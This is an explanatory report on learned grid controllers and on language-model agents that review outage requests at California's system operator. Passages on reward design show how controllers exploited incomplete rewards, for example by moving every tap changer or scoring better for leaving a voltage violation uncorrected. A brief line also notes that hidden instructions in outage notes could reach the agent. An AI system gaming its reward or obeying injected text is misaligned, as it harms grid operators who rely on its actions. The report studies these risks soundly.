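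*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) describes voltage control as partly human and partly automatic. Generators usually follow a voltage schedule from the system operator, while capacitors may respond to local measurements, a person or a central optimisation program. The best combination of settings is hard to find because one adjustment changes the voltage at many buses. No known method solves every large case of the full calculation quickly. Nearly all commercial tools use a simplified version, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020).

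Reinforcement learning moves the slow computation to training. Diao and colleagues report that their trained controller produces new settings in less than 20 milliseconds.

### Observations, actions and reward

Grid Mind is a voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a research arm of State Grid, the company that runs most of China's electricity network. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes its training. Each episode starts with a simulated network whose loads have changed at random. The controller observes the voltage and phase angle at each bus and the power flowing along each line. It then chooses a voltage set point of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 per unit for each of five generators.

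A power flow program calculates the resulting voltages, which determine the controller's reward. According to Thayer and Overbye, the reward is +100 if every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05, −50 if any is moderately outside that band, and −100 if any is below 0.8 or above 1.25. The controller tries again until it succeeds, the calculation fails or it runs out of attempts. Its final score is the average reward. If each failed attempt earns −50, correcting the voltages on the first attempt scores 100, on the second 25 and on the third 0.

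Training aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards:

Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … | s, a]

The symbols s, a and γ mean the same as for the simulated battery traders that used Q-learning, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Those traders stored their Q values in a table. Voltages vary continuously, so a table would need infinitely many entries, and Grid Mind instead estimates the Q values with a neural network.

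Maximising the average score can be a poor fit for a power grid. Suppose one policy always scores 60, while another scores 100 in 99 per cent of cases and −1,000 in the rest. The second averages 89, so training would select it. Grid engineers normally require the network to survive any single equipment failure, however rare. To hold a learned controller to the same standard, a designer has to make the penalty for disaster large enough or enforce the requirement separately.

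### Grid Mind's results in simulation

The 2019 tests used the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard network with five generators and 11 loads. Loads varied between 80 and 120 per cent of normal. During the first few hundred of 10,000 episodes, the controller needed several attempts to correct the voltages, but later it usually needed only one. When each episode also had a line out of service, the trained controller needed fewer than two actions in most cases. *Grid Mind*, a set of slides by Shi and Wang (2019), reports similar progress on a 200-bus model of an Illinois-like network.

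Thayer and Overbye repeated the 14-bus experiment and examined what the trained controller did. Without line outages, it succeeded in all 5,000 test cases but used only two of the 3,125 possible combinations of set points. The task was much easier than it looked because three generators in the standard network start above 1.05 per unit, so every episode began with voltages that were too high. Low voltage never occurred, even at the heaviest load. An engineer could have specified the two combinations by hand.

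With line outages, the success rate fell to 83.8 per cent. If the first action failed, the controller sometimes repeated it or cycled through the same actions until the episode ended.

This reproduction may not match the original exactly. Shi and Wang's slides count only 120 actions, the number of ways to assign five different set points to five generators. In that version, one generator is always at 0.95 and another at 1.05, whatever the network needs.

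Thayer and Overbye then built a harder test on the same small network. Total load ranged from 60 to 140 per cent of normal, the generators in use changed, set points started at random values and one line was always out of service. They compared learned controllers with random actions and with a simple rule that finds the bus with the worst voltage and adjusts the electrically nearest generator. The learned controllers in this table observed only voltages.

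| Controller | Share of cases with bad voltages that it corrected |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 16.5% |
| Learned, basic version | 6.0% |
| Learned, no repeated actions | 31.8% |
| Learned, no repeated actions and rescaled voltages | 36.2% |
| The same, with a different reward | 9.6% |
| Nearest-generator rule | 40.8% |

The rule's score was modest, but Thayer and Overbye suspect that few of the remaining cases had any solution, because the generators had reached their reactive power limits. If so, the best learned controllers came fairly close to what was possible, though only after the two engineers had stopped them from repeating actions. On networks of 200 and 500 buses, no learned controller beat the rule either, and some on the larger network did worse than random actions.

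The comparison slightly favours the rule because it had a model of the network. Thayer and Overbye also kept most of the learning program's default settings, and newer algorithms may do better. Still, a comparison with a simple rule is much more informative than a rising reward curve, which shows only that a controller performs better than it did earlier in training.

### What ran in the Jiangsu control centre

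In November 2019 the developers installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of State Grid. It covered the high-voltage network serving the city of Zhangjiagang, which had 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from the energy management system, the control centre's main software, and calculated a voltage set point for each plant. The set points had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and lines within their ratings, while reducing transmission losses by at least 0.5 per cent.

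The prototype used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which can choose any set point within a range instead of one from a short list. Its training objective adds a second term to the reward:

maximise E[Σₜ (rₜ + α Hₜ)]

H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its actions are in a given state, and α sets the weight of that entropy. The extra term makes the controller less likely to settle on the first action that works, as the 14-bus controller did with its two combinations.

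The published results cover six weeks, from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. In that time the team collected 7,249 snapshots, and Diao and colleagues report valid controls for 99.41 per cent of them. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 snapshots. The controller's settings corrected 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five. On average, losses fell by 3.6 per cent.

These figures, including the 3.6 per cent saving, appear to have been calculated rather than measured on the actual lines. The team's conclusion describes the work as numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment, which means that the data were live but a power flow program calculated what the settings would have done.

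The snapshots also cover only about 60 per cent of the 12,096 five-minute intervals in six weeks. A patent on the method, *Multi-Objective Real-Time Power Flow Control Method Using Soft Actor-Critic* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), includes a step that skips any snapshot for which the power flow calculation fails, which may account for some of the missing intervals. If the controller ran every five minutes for a year and failed to give valid controls in 0.59 per cent of cases, it would fail about 620 times. Staff could ignore bad advice, but a closed-loop system would need a backup to take over each time.

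The split between training and test data raises another doubt. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them all, and used 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. If copies of one snapshot could land in both sets, as this description suggests, most test snapshots had already appeared in training (96 per cent of them, if there were three copies of each). The real-time figures may not have this problem, because the team retrained the controller only twice a week and new snapshots kept arriving. Diao and colleagues don't report results for new snapshots separately.

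Grid Mind appears to have advised operators rather than controlled the grid itself. In the 2019 design, human operators verify each action before it is carried out, and Shi and Wang's slides include the same step. The slides describe Grid Mind as an assistant to operators in the medium term and as the core of a power system operation "ROBOT" in the long term. The patent's example set-up, which may not be the Jiangsu installation, shows users the suggested command and its expected effect.

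The most direct evidence is in the 2020 paper, where Diao and colleagues mention a separate pilot "underway" to apply learned voltage control in closed loop by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They are unlikely to have described closed-loop control as a future step if the Zhangjiagang prototype had already been moving generator set points by itself.

Staff have time to review and approve a recommendation for five power plants every five minutes, whereas battery bids in Australia are too numerous for this. Calculating the recommendation in 20 milliseconds brings little benefit in normal operation, because the next snapshot is nearly five minutes away.

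### Tests on a model of New England

Di Shi, one of Grid Mind's developers, later worked with engineers from ISO New England, the system operator for six north-eastern US states. Their paper, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), addresses questions that operators would ask before trusting such a controller. The tests took place in simulation, although the title refers to real-world systems.

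| Operators' concern | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The network model is wrong | Train on 14-bus and 200-bus models with errors of up to 20% in line impedances, then test on correct ones | Voltages still corrected, but an effect on losses |
| A line fails | Disconnect the ten most heavily loaded lines of the 200-bus model at random, and use 20 selected outages in New England | Voltages generally restored |
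| An unfamiliar outage occurs | 5,000 New England cases with ten new outages of one or two lines | All violations corrected in one step |
| Equipment moves too often | Reward the controller for leaving tap changers alone on the 200-bus model | Fewer movements |

The results with wrong impedances matter because a real network never matches its model exactly. A controller that had memorised the training model's behaviour would have failed this test. The 5,000 successes with unfamiliar outages are also encouraging, but they come from only ten outages, repeated under different load and generation conditions.

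After simplification, the New England model has about 3,400 lines and transformers, so there are as many possible single outages and about 5.8 million possible pairs. Most pairs are harmless because the two lines are far apart, so engineers can concentrate on a much smaller number, but thirty is still a small sample. In some cases, disconnecting the line corrected the voltages before the controller acted, and these cases received the maximum score of 500.

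The team did not compare the controllers with conventional optimisation, a simple rule or an experienced operator. Such comparisons matter because a task that looks difficult can have an easy answer, as Thayer and Overbye found. Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results prove the controllers suitable for real power grids, but the tests are a reasonable basis for a trial in which operators see the advice and compare it with their own decisions.

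Their paper is more specific about the limits of each algorithm. A deep Q-network has to choose from a fixed list of actions, which contained 625 combinations of settings for a handful of generators on part of the 200-bus model. It learned more slowly and adapted less well than an algorithm that used continuous settings, but that algorithm needed more computing and more careful tuning. The team left extreme conditions, such as a very high share of renewable power, to future work.

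### When the reward leaves something out

The 200-bus tests also include a case in which the reward produced unwanted actions. The controller could move 17 tap changers, and in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases it moved all of them. Tap changers are mechanical and wear out with use, so an operator would try to solve the problem with as few movements as possible. The original reward depended only on the voltages, so training gave the controller no reason to limit its movements.

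Shi and colleagues solved this by giving the controller an extra reward, ε, for each tap changer it left alone. As they raised ε, the controller moved fewer tap changers, which also shows that many of the original movements were unnecessary.

Too large a bonus would create the opposite problem. In a constructed example, correcting the voltages earns 100, leaving them uncorrected costs 50, and the correction requires ten of the 17 tap changers to move. If the bonus ε for each tap changer that does not move is 5, correcting the voltages scores 100 + 7 × 5 = 135 and doing nothing scores −50 + 17 × 5 = 35. If ε is 20, correcting them scores 240 and doing nothing scores 290, so a controller that maximises its score on that step would leave the voltages outside their limits.

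The reward that Diao and colleagues published for Jiangsu has a similar weakness on paper. If any limit is broken, the reward depends only on the size of the violation. Otherwise it depends on the change in losses. When one bus is above its voltage limit and no lines are overloaded, the reward is −(V − 1.07)(V − 0.97)/100, where V is the bus voltage. The outcomes below are hypothetical, but their scores follow from the published formula.

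| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| One bus at 1.08, just above its limit | −0.00001 |
| All voltages within limits, losses unchanged | −1 |
| All voltages within limits, losses up by 2% | −100 |
| All voltages within limits, losses down by 1% | +60 |

Taken literally, the formula gives the controller a better score for leaving a small violation than for correcting it without reducing losses. Measuring the voltage in kilovolts would raise the penalty for the violation only to about 0.5, too little to change this. The problem would rarely arise in Jiangsu, where the controller could usually correct the voltages and reduce losses together, earning the large positive reward. It could matter when a correction increases losses. The program may have scaled the numbers differently, and nothing in the results shows that the controller left violations uncorrected for this reason.

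Even a sensible-looking reward can fail in training. Thayer and Overbye's main reward gave credit in proportion to how far each voltage moved towards its permitted band. The alternative in their table brought the success rate down to 9.6 per cent. It took the number of buses whose voltage moved in the right direction, subtracted the number whose voltage moved in the wrong direction, and kept every reward between −1 and 1. One likely reason it failed is that tiny improvements at many buses could earn as much as large ones. They noticed the failure because they had a random controller for comparison.

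### Rerouting power by switching substations

The second job for reinforcement learning is to relieve overloaded lines. Operators can do this by telling some generators to produce more and others less, but they usually have to pay for the change. They can also switch connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing.

Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines and generators connect. Normally a closed switch joins the busbars, so they act as one bus. Opening the switch splits the substation into two buses, and operators can choose which equipment goes on each.

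Suppose two generators at a substation each produce 150 MW, and two lines carry the power to a city. The second line has twice the reactance of the first. Reactance is the main opposition to alternating current on a transmission line, so the 300 MW divides into 200 MW on the first line and 100 MW on the second. If each line can carry at most 180 MW, the first is overloaded. Connecting one generator and one line to each busbar makes each line carry 150 MW without changing either generator's output.

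After the split, if either line fails, the generator on the same busbar loses its route to the city and the network suddenly loses 150 MW. An arrangement that relieves an existing overload can therefore leave the grid less able to survive the next failure, so a controller has to take both into account.

If n pieces of equipment can each connect to either of two busbars, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements, because swapping the busbars changes nothing. Six pieces give 32 arrangements, and five such substations together have more than 33 million, though operators could rule out some arrangements that would disconnect something. Power flows also jump when a switch opens, so methods that improve the settings gradually don't work well.

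Operators rely on experience and a limited set of familiar switching actions. A program that searches more widely might find cheap solutions they have missed.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

France's system operator, RTE, developed a simulator for this problem and used it in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each competing program controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. At each step it receives the demand, generation, line loadings and switch positions, then makes a change or does nothing. The simulator then calculates the new flows. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The run ends early if this leads to a blackout.

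The competitions score programs on the cost of running the grid, including energy lost in the lines and payments for changing generators' output, and add a heavy penalty for a blackout, so avoiding blackouts matters far more than small savings. A week has 2,016 steps. Suppose normal operation costs 1 unit per step and each step after a blackout costs 20. A program that avoids a blackout all week has a total cost of 2,016 units. One that reduces the operating cost to 0.9 per step but causes a blackout after 1,500 steps has a total cost of 1,350 + 516 × 20 = 11,670.

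A very simple program can do fairly well on a small grid. Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, trained a controller on a single well-chosen scenario for the 14-bus network. It then kept the grid running for a full week in 965 of 1,000 different scenarios. A failure rate of 3.5 per cent a week would be terrible for an unsupervised controller, which would have about a 16 per cent chance of getting through a year if the weeks were independent. The three researchers, one of whom worked for the Dutch system operator TenneT, present the method as a source of suggestions for control room staff, who could reject the bad ones.

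Unexpected outages are harder for learned controllers to handle. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that controllers in the competition environment struggle to adapt when lines disconnect. It proposes training a second program as an adversary and then training the controller against it. This exposes the controller to bad situations that random scenarios would rarely produce, but only to the kinds that the adversary can create.

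Successful entries have tended to combine learning with a search through simulated actions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites several such methods. One of them, described in *Action set based policy optimization for safe power grid management*, won the 2020 competition. Its neural network only proposes a short list of actions. The program then tests each one in the simulator and carries out the best one that stays within the limits.

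*Power grid congestion management via topology optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), also cited in the survey, adapts the method Google DeepMind developed for chess and Go. AlphaZero searches several moves ahead, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate how well each resulting position will turn out. The network then trains on the results of the search.

Looking ahead is useful on a grid because one switching action can make a later one possible or impossible. With 200 possible actions, there are 8 million sequences of three. If the search considers only the five actions that the neural network ranks highest at each step, 125 sequences remain. How well this works depends on how accurately the network ranks actions, because the search will never consider a good action that the network has left out.

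Programs that don't learn can use the same simulator. A typical rule-based program does nothing until a line approaches its limit. It then simulates every action on a prepared list and picks the one that leaves the most spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line. Its main weaknesses are that it can be slow when the list is long and that it considers only the next step. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) compared advanced rule-based and learned controllers and found that the rule-based ones were still competitive.

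A fair comparison would give the learned and rule-based programs the same list of actions, computing time and access to the simulator. Otherwise the learned program might win because it can test its actions, which a rule-based program could do too. Some researchers now use learning mainly to save time. The 2025 survey cites work on imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy another program's choices. It also cites work on graph neural networks, which process a grid as a set of connected points and so should cope better when the connections change.

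System operators have become more demanding about the tests. Researchers from RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz helped build *RL2Grid* (2025), a standard set of grid control tasks that uses RTE's simulator and includes operators' rules and safety constraints. The team tested popular reinforcement learning algorithms on these tasks and concluded that power grids need new algorithms. Existing methods have trouble with hard physical limits, random events and long-term goals. The winning programs depended on search and simulation, which is consistent with this conclusion.

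### What a safety layer guarantees

The simulator check in the 2020 winner is a form of safety layer. More generally, a safety layer takes the action a that the policy proposes and replaces it with the closest permitted action a′:

minimise |a′ − a|² subject to g(s, a′) ≤ u

Here g predicts the voltages or line flows that the action a would produce, and u contains their limits. If a is already permitted, the layer does not change it.

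For example, a bus is at 1.04 per unit and its limit is 1.05. The layer's model predicts that each 0.01 increase in a generator's set point raises the bus voltage by 0.005. The policy outputs an increase of 0.04, which would bring the bus to 1.06. The layer reduces the increase to 0.02, which brings the predicted voltage to 1.05.

If the model and the measurements are correct and a permitted action exists, a safety layer of this kind keeps the listed quantities within their limits after every action, even if the policy produces random numbers. Engineers can check the layer without understanding the policy's neural network.

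The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If a line has gone out of service but the model still includes it, the same increase of 0.01 might raise the bus voltage by 0.007. The increase of 0.02 would then bring the bus to 1.054, above its limit. A safety margin reduces this risk. If the layer uses a limit of 1.045, it allows an increase of only 0.01, and the true voltage is 1.047. But a wide margin blocks some useful actions, and no fixed margin covers every error.

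In Jiangsu, the control centre's power flow program both trained the controller and checked its settings. An error in the program's network data could therefore lead the controller to choose bad settings that still pass the check. Checking against an independent model, or against measured voltages after each small change, would protect better against such errors. False measurements cause the same problem, because the check is reliable only if the grid is in the state the readings indicate.

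The check misses some dangers. The Grid Mind researchers considered only the steady conditions before and after an action, not the brief disturbance in between, so a switching action could pass such a check and still cause a harmful swing. The layer also enforces only the limits its designers have listed. It wouldn't have stopped the controller from moving all 17 tap changers unless those limits had included wear.

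A series of permitted actions can also lead to a bad position. Suppose a controller uses nearly all of its generators' reactive power to reduce losses while keeping every voltage within limits. If a line then fails, too little reactive power remains to support the voltage, and the layer has no permitted action left. Preventing this requires a further constraint, such as a minimum reserve of reactive power or a check that the grid could survive each likely failure. The system also needs a fallback for when this happens anyway, as it did in the cooling trials, where some combinations of limits left the software with no permitted action.

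### Learned control on live transmission networks

Conventional power systems already use closed-loop voltage control that does not require a learned model. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes such systems in France, Italy and China, which have three levels. Regulators on individual generators respond within seconds, a second level controls the voltage at selected buses over several minutes, and an optimiser reduces losses over periods from 15 minutes to several hours.

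The same paper, which comes from Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities and a State Grid company, reports tests in the control centre of a province in East China. Conventional voltage control was already running there around the clock. The team trained a controller on about 6,000 snapshots and tested it on about 3,000. The controller corrected all voltage violations in at most two steps, and another version also cut losses by about 1 per cent on average.

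Another controller dealt with overloaded lines by changing generators' output. The team used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020, a third of them for testing. The controller kept five important transmission routes below 90 per cent of their limits in at most three steps, changing generator output by no more than 5 per cent. For all the province's high-voltage lines, it needed up to four steps and changes of up to 8 per cent.

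The paper does not make clear whether any of these commands reached real equipment. It describes the learned actions as tested "on top of" the existing closed-loop controls, which could mean live operation. But it also describes a power flow program that checks each action beforehand, and the case studies use the control centre's software to represent the grid. More likely, the learned controllers worked on recorded conditions after the conventional controls had acted, and software calculated the results. If so, the paper's claim of better performance than existing methods rests on how the learned controllers handled violations that conventional control had left, and the two were never tested under the same conditions.

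The paper also claims that a trained controller no longer needs an accurate real-time model of the whole system. This is true when the controller chooses an action, but the developers recommend retraining it daily in an accurate simulator and running a power flow check before each action. A control centre would therefore still have to maintain the model.

No clear public report has emerged of a learned policy controlling voltages or switching substations on a live transmission network without human approval in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because utilities don't have to publish their trials and a Chinese trial might appear only in local technical reports. The most specific lead is still State Grid's closed-loop pilot with capacitors and reactors, which Diao and colleagues mentioned in 2020. The pilot's small zone would have limited the damage from a bad action,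 but no published result seems to show whether it went into service.

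## Language-model agents for outage review at the California system operator

Learned voltage controllers have mostly stayed in simulators, but the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) already uses Genie, a tool built on language models, every day. Genie, developed by the Minnesota software company Open Access Technology International (OATI), helps staff check requests to take equipment out of service. CAISO manages the power system for about 80 per cent of California and part of Nevada, according to GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California's Electric Grid*.

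### Why outage requests need checking

An outage here is a period when a line, transformer or power station is out of service or can't work at full capacity. Customers normally keep their power. Owners file requests for planned maintenance and report failures. Market software and reliability studies use these records, so a wrong entry can distort the schedule for the whole network. PJM's control room had this kind of trouble in the December 2022 storm, when its information about which power stations could run was badly wrong. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO's technology staff, compares the checking to airport security, because staff have to verify every entry and a single error can have serious consequences.

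RC West, the part of CAISO that oversees reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new outage requests for power stations and 200 for transmission equipment every day, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. About 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend roughly 40 hours in total reviewing each day of outages. If those hours cover all 700 new requests, each one gets about 3.4 minutes. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, and these figures come from an account of a panel that OATI convened at an engineering conference in Montreal in 2026.

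Some problems appear only when outage requests are considered together. Suppose a city needs 850 MW and has a 400 MW power station and two lines that can each bring in 500 MW. The city can still get 900 MW with one line out, or 1,000 MW with the power station out. If both are out on the same day, it can get only 500 MW. Among 3,000 active outages there are about 4.5 million pairs, and someone has to find the few that are dangerous together.

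CAISO once mistakenly ordered a blackout of nearly 300,000 homes and businesses in San Diego County. Electricity Forum's *Explanation of blackout falls short, critics say* reports that the county's biggest power station had a scheduled outage starting at midnight, and a worker didn't notice that this would leave too little local generation. Staff then ordered the local utility to cut off customers, although CAISO's rules didn't require it. Genie's developers are trying to help staff work out the effects of outages and apply procedures, the two tasks that went wrong here, but nothing published shows that Genie would have prevented this blackout.

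CAISO tells companies in RC West's area to check the list of next-day outages because requests sent from other computer systems sometimes fail to register properly. A tool that reads only that list can't flag a request missing from it.

### How Genie works

OATI first met with more than 200 CAISO staff over several months, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. It then trained the tool's models on past outages, operating procedures and CAISO's own dictionary of terms. In July 2025, staff were testing four agents one at a time so that errors would be easier to trace. By the time of the 2026 panel, staff were using the tool in production.

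The version Khuhro describes divides the work among several agents. A workflow agent reviews the next day's outages every night and writes a report that flags anomalies. An advisor agent answers questions about procedures and past outages, with citations. A recon agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Another program, the orchestrator, starts agents and lets them share information. Staff see the results in a chat window, in the nightly reports and on a map that shows how much spare capacity each area has.

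The answers with citations rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the language model along with the question. In a common version, the software first turns every passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It does the same with the question and scores each passage by

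similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The passages with the highest scores go to the model, which writes an answer and cites them.

This can find connections that a keyword search would miss. The main group of lines between California and Oregon is called both Path 66 and the California-Oregon Intertie (COI), so a search for "COI" would skip a request that mentions only Path 66. Khuhro gives the example of a general chatbot misreading COI as "certificate of insurance".

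Citations make it easier to catch an invented answer, but they don't reveal an omission. If five requests could limit Path 66 tomorrow and the search finds only four, the answer will cite four requests correctly and still be incomplete. The reader would have to know about the fifth request or search another way to notice.

### One request from filing to shutdown

The path of a request for a power station outage follows from CAISO's *Generation Outages* (2026), with Genie's nightly review added.

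| Stage | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The owner's representative enters the dates, the type of work and a short description | The owner |
| Sorting | CAISO's outage system labels the request as planned or forced, and decides whether it needs final approval on the day | Fixed rules |
| Study | Engineers assess the effect on reliability | Planning staff confirm or deny, and the reliability coordinator also reviews |
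| Nightly review | Genie compares the request with past ones and flags anything odd | Reviewers decide what to do about a flag |
| Start | The owner asks to begin, and the record changes to "out" at the scheduled time if CAISO has agreed | A dispatcher in the control room |
| Return | The owner asks to reconnect the plant | A dispatcher in the control room |

If an owner planned to shut down a 200 MW plant for a boiler inspection but entered a reduction of 20 MW, the market software would count on 180 MW that wouldn't be available. The outage would also no longer automatically need a dispatcher's final approval, which is required for reductions of 50 MW or more, though another rule could still require it.

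Genie could catch this in two ways. Its search for similar outages might show that earlier boiler inspections took the whole plant out of service. Its keyword search might find "unit offline" in the free-text notes, which contradicts a 20 MW reduction. The report would then flag the mismatch, and a reviewer could call the owner. Reading the notes also exposes Genie to any instructions an attacker hides in them.

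Some outages can start without a person approving them that day. CAISO's *Transmission Outages* (2023) says that if a line outage doesn't need final approval, the owner notifies CAISO at the scheduled time and goes ahead. Planning staff have already confirmed such an outage, but nobody in the control room has to look at it again before it starts. CAISO's generation procedure is inconsistent about smaller outages. One passage allows them to proceed without an operator's approval, but the next has a dispatcher approve requests to start both smaller and larger outages.

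Under the sorting rules, staff can add the requirement for final approval to any request but can't remove it once the system has applied it. The same restriction would suit a learned model. If the model could only add approval requirements, its mistakes would waste dispatchers' time but wouldn't let a dangerous outage through.

### Eight minutes a night, and no published error rate

Khuhro reports that the tool analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and that looking up a procedure or diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. These are the vendor's figures, although a CAISO adviser presented the work at the panel. CAISO's own published account dates from the pilot and gives the number of requests handled, but not the tool's speed or accuracy.

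The eight minutes of processing time can't be compared directly with the analysts' 40 hours, because reviewers still have to read the report, investigate the flags and decide. At the time of the pilot, CAISO was still working out how long a review took without the tool, and no comparison of staff hours before and after seems to be public. OATI's *AI Genie* advertises that California's operators have cut workflows "from weeks to minutes", which is hard to reconcile with work that staff were already finishing every day.

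No error rate for Genie appears to be public either, and judging it would require at least two. Suppose that 10 of 500 requests contain a serious mistake, and the tool flags 50 requests, including nine of the ten. Its recall (the share of mistakes it finds) is then 90 per cent, but its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is only 18 per cent. Low precision wastes reviewers' time and may lead them to dismiss flags. Low recall is more dangerous because the missed request looks just like the 449 sound requests that the tool didn't flag.

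Someone at the panel asked how to test for missed events. The answer was to compare the tool with established methods, validate each use separately and keep people involved as a second check. The first two would produce the missing figures. CAISO could mix old requests that contain known mistakes with sound ones and count how many of the mistakes Genie finds. The third works only if people still examine the requests the tool hasn't flagged.

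### What an "autonomous agent" can change

Khuhro's list of components includes "autonomous agents", which combine the other agents' functions and start when an event or the orchestrator triggers them. On its product page, OATI lists an "Autonomy Agent" and promises "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy", which is close to a contradiction. Before the tool went into use, however, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan expected its suggestions to remain advisory and operators to keep the final decision. Khuhro likewise says reviewers retain final authority.

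The two descriptions are consistent if "autonomous" means only that the software starts an analysis without being asked. Genie's publicly known outputs are reports, alerts, answers and maps. Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice-president at OATI, therefore exaggerated when he told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to actively manage power outages with AI.

Neither CAISO nor OATI has said publicly whether any agent can alter an outage record. Once a dispatcher has approved a start, the outage system automatically changes the record to "out" at the scheduled time, and the owner may then begin work. An agent with permission to enter approvals could therefore clear a power station to shut down without directly controlling any equipment. Even editing the number of megawatts in a record would affect dispatch through the market software.

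The safest arrangement is to give the agents an account that can read outage records but not change them. Instructing a language model to give only advice offers weaker protection. At the same panel, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models may not follow instructions, for instance by answering in the wrong database query language. That error is harmless if the query fails to run, but a model with permission to change records could do real damage by failing to follow an instruction.

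### Other tools for control rooms and grid studies

EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, has developed an assistant called aLLarMa for questions about alarms and network data. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) says that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented facts. This separation should stop the model from inventing alarms, provided the table of results comes straight from the database, but the model can still misunderstand the question. For example, an operator who asks at 2:10 p.m. for alarms from the last hour might get real alarms from 1 to 2 p.m. but none from the ten most recent minutes. Such mistakes matter more now that aLLarMa also suggests basic actions, a feature EPRI added in 2026.

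EPRI's second tool, Raphson, does engineering studies. It drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then creates agents that run batches of simulations, fix basic problems and write a report. On long jobs, a new agent takes over after the previous one has processed a set amount of text, starting with the same objective and the latest files. The tool also stores lessons from earlier sessions, so a wrong lesson could affect later studies. EPRI's design includes a check for whether a new lesson contradicts an old one, but this could miss a wrong lesson that agrees with an earlier mistake.

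PNNL's agents retrieve data in a standard format and leave the physics calculations to a conventional power flow program. They look for overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages, check the limits of nearby generators and recommend an action. They then repeat the contingency analysis with that action included, calculating what would happen if each important piece of equipment failed. This catches a bad recommendation if the data are right, but PNNL warns that stale data can lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

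PNNL is also working with Amazon Web Services on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines language models with explicit knowledge and rules, in this case about how electricity flows. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes plans to test it in PNNL's control centre on scenarios such as wildfires and hurricanes. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has the alarm prototype that ends each offer with a yes-or-no question.

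| Tool | What the software does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Genie (OATI and CAISO) | Flags requests, answers questions, sends alerts | Decisions on outages |
| aLLarMa (EPRI) | Finds and explains alarms, suggests basic actions | Any action on the grid |
| Raphson (EPRI) | Runs simulations and writes reports | Approving the scope and reviewing the results |
| PNNL's agents | Retrieve data, run power flow programs, recommend actions | Acting on a recommendation |
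| Alarm prototype (National Laboratory of the Rockies) | Analyses alarms, runs simulations, offers a next step | Saying yes or no to each offer |

In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which check whether the grid can take a new power station or large customer. Operators who use such a tool in real time will have less time to check its answers than the staff who read a nightly report.

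### How often language models fail at grid tasks

Most public accounts of these tools describe failures but not how often they occur. PNNL reports that language models have a limited grasp of formal grid models and invent types of data that don't exist, but Khuhro's account gives no rate.

One of the few quantitative tests concerns engineering simulations, a task closer to Raphson's than to Genie's. In *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations*, Jia, Cui and Hug (2025) set 69 tasks for two simulation packages. Without special support, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview succeeded in fewer than 30 per cent of the complex tasks. The researchers then built a system that retrieved relevant documentation and returned error messages so that the model could try again. This system succeeded in about 93 per cent of tasks with one package and 97 per cent with the other.

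Those models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on their own. The improvement from retrieval and error messages still shows how much performance depends on the software around the model. But simulation is a favourable case for this method, because when a program crashes, the model can use the error message to correct itself. It would get no such message if an outage report overlooked a conflict.

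Failure rates of 3 to 7 per cent would be tolerable in a study that an engineer reviews over several days, but in a nightly review of 500 requests they would mean 15 to 35 faulty analyses. Most of the faults would probably concern minor details, but reviewers wouldn't know in advance which ones did.

### How approval can become a formality

A person who approves recommendations protects the grid only if they would reject a bad one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people do this in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. On the monitoring task, these participants did worse than those without the computer. They missed events that the computer hadn't pointed out, and followed wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments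 contradicted them.

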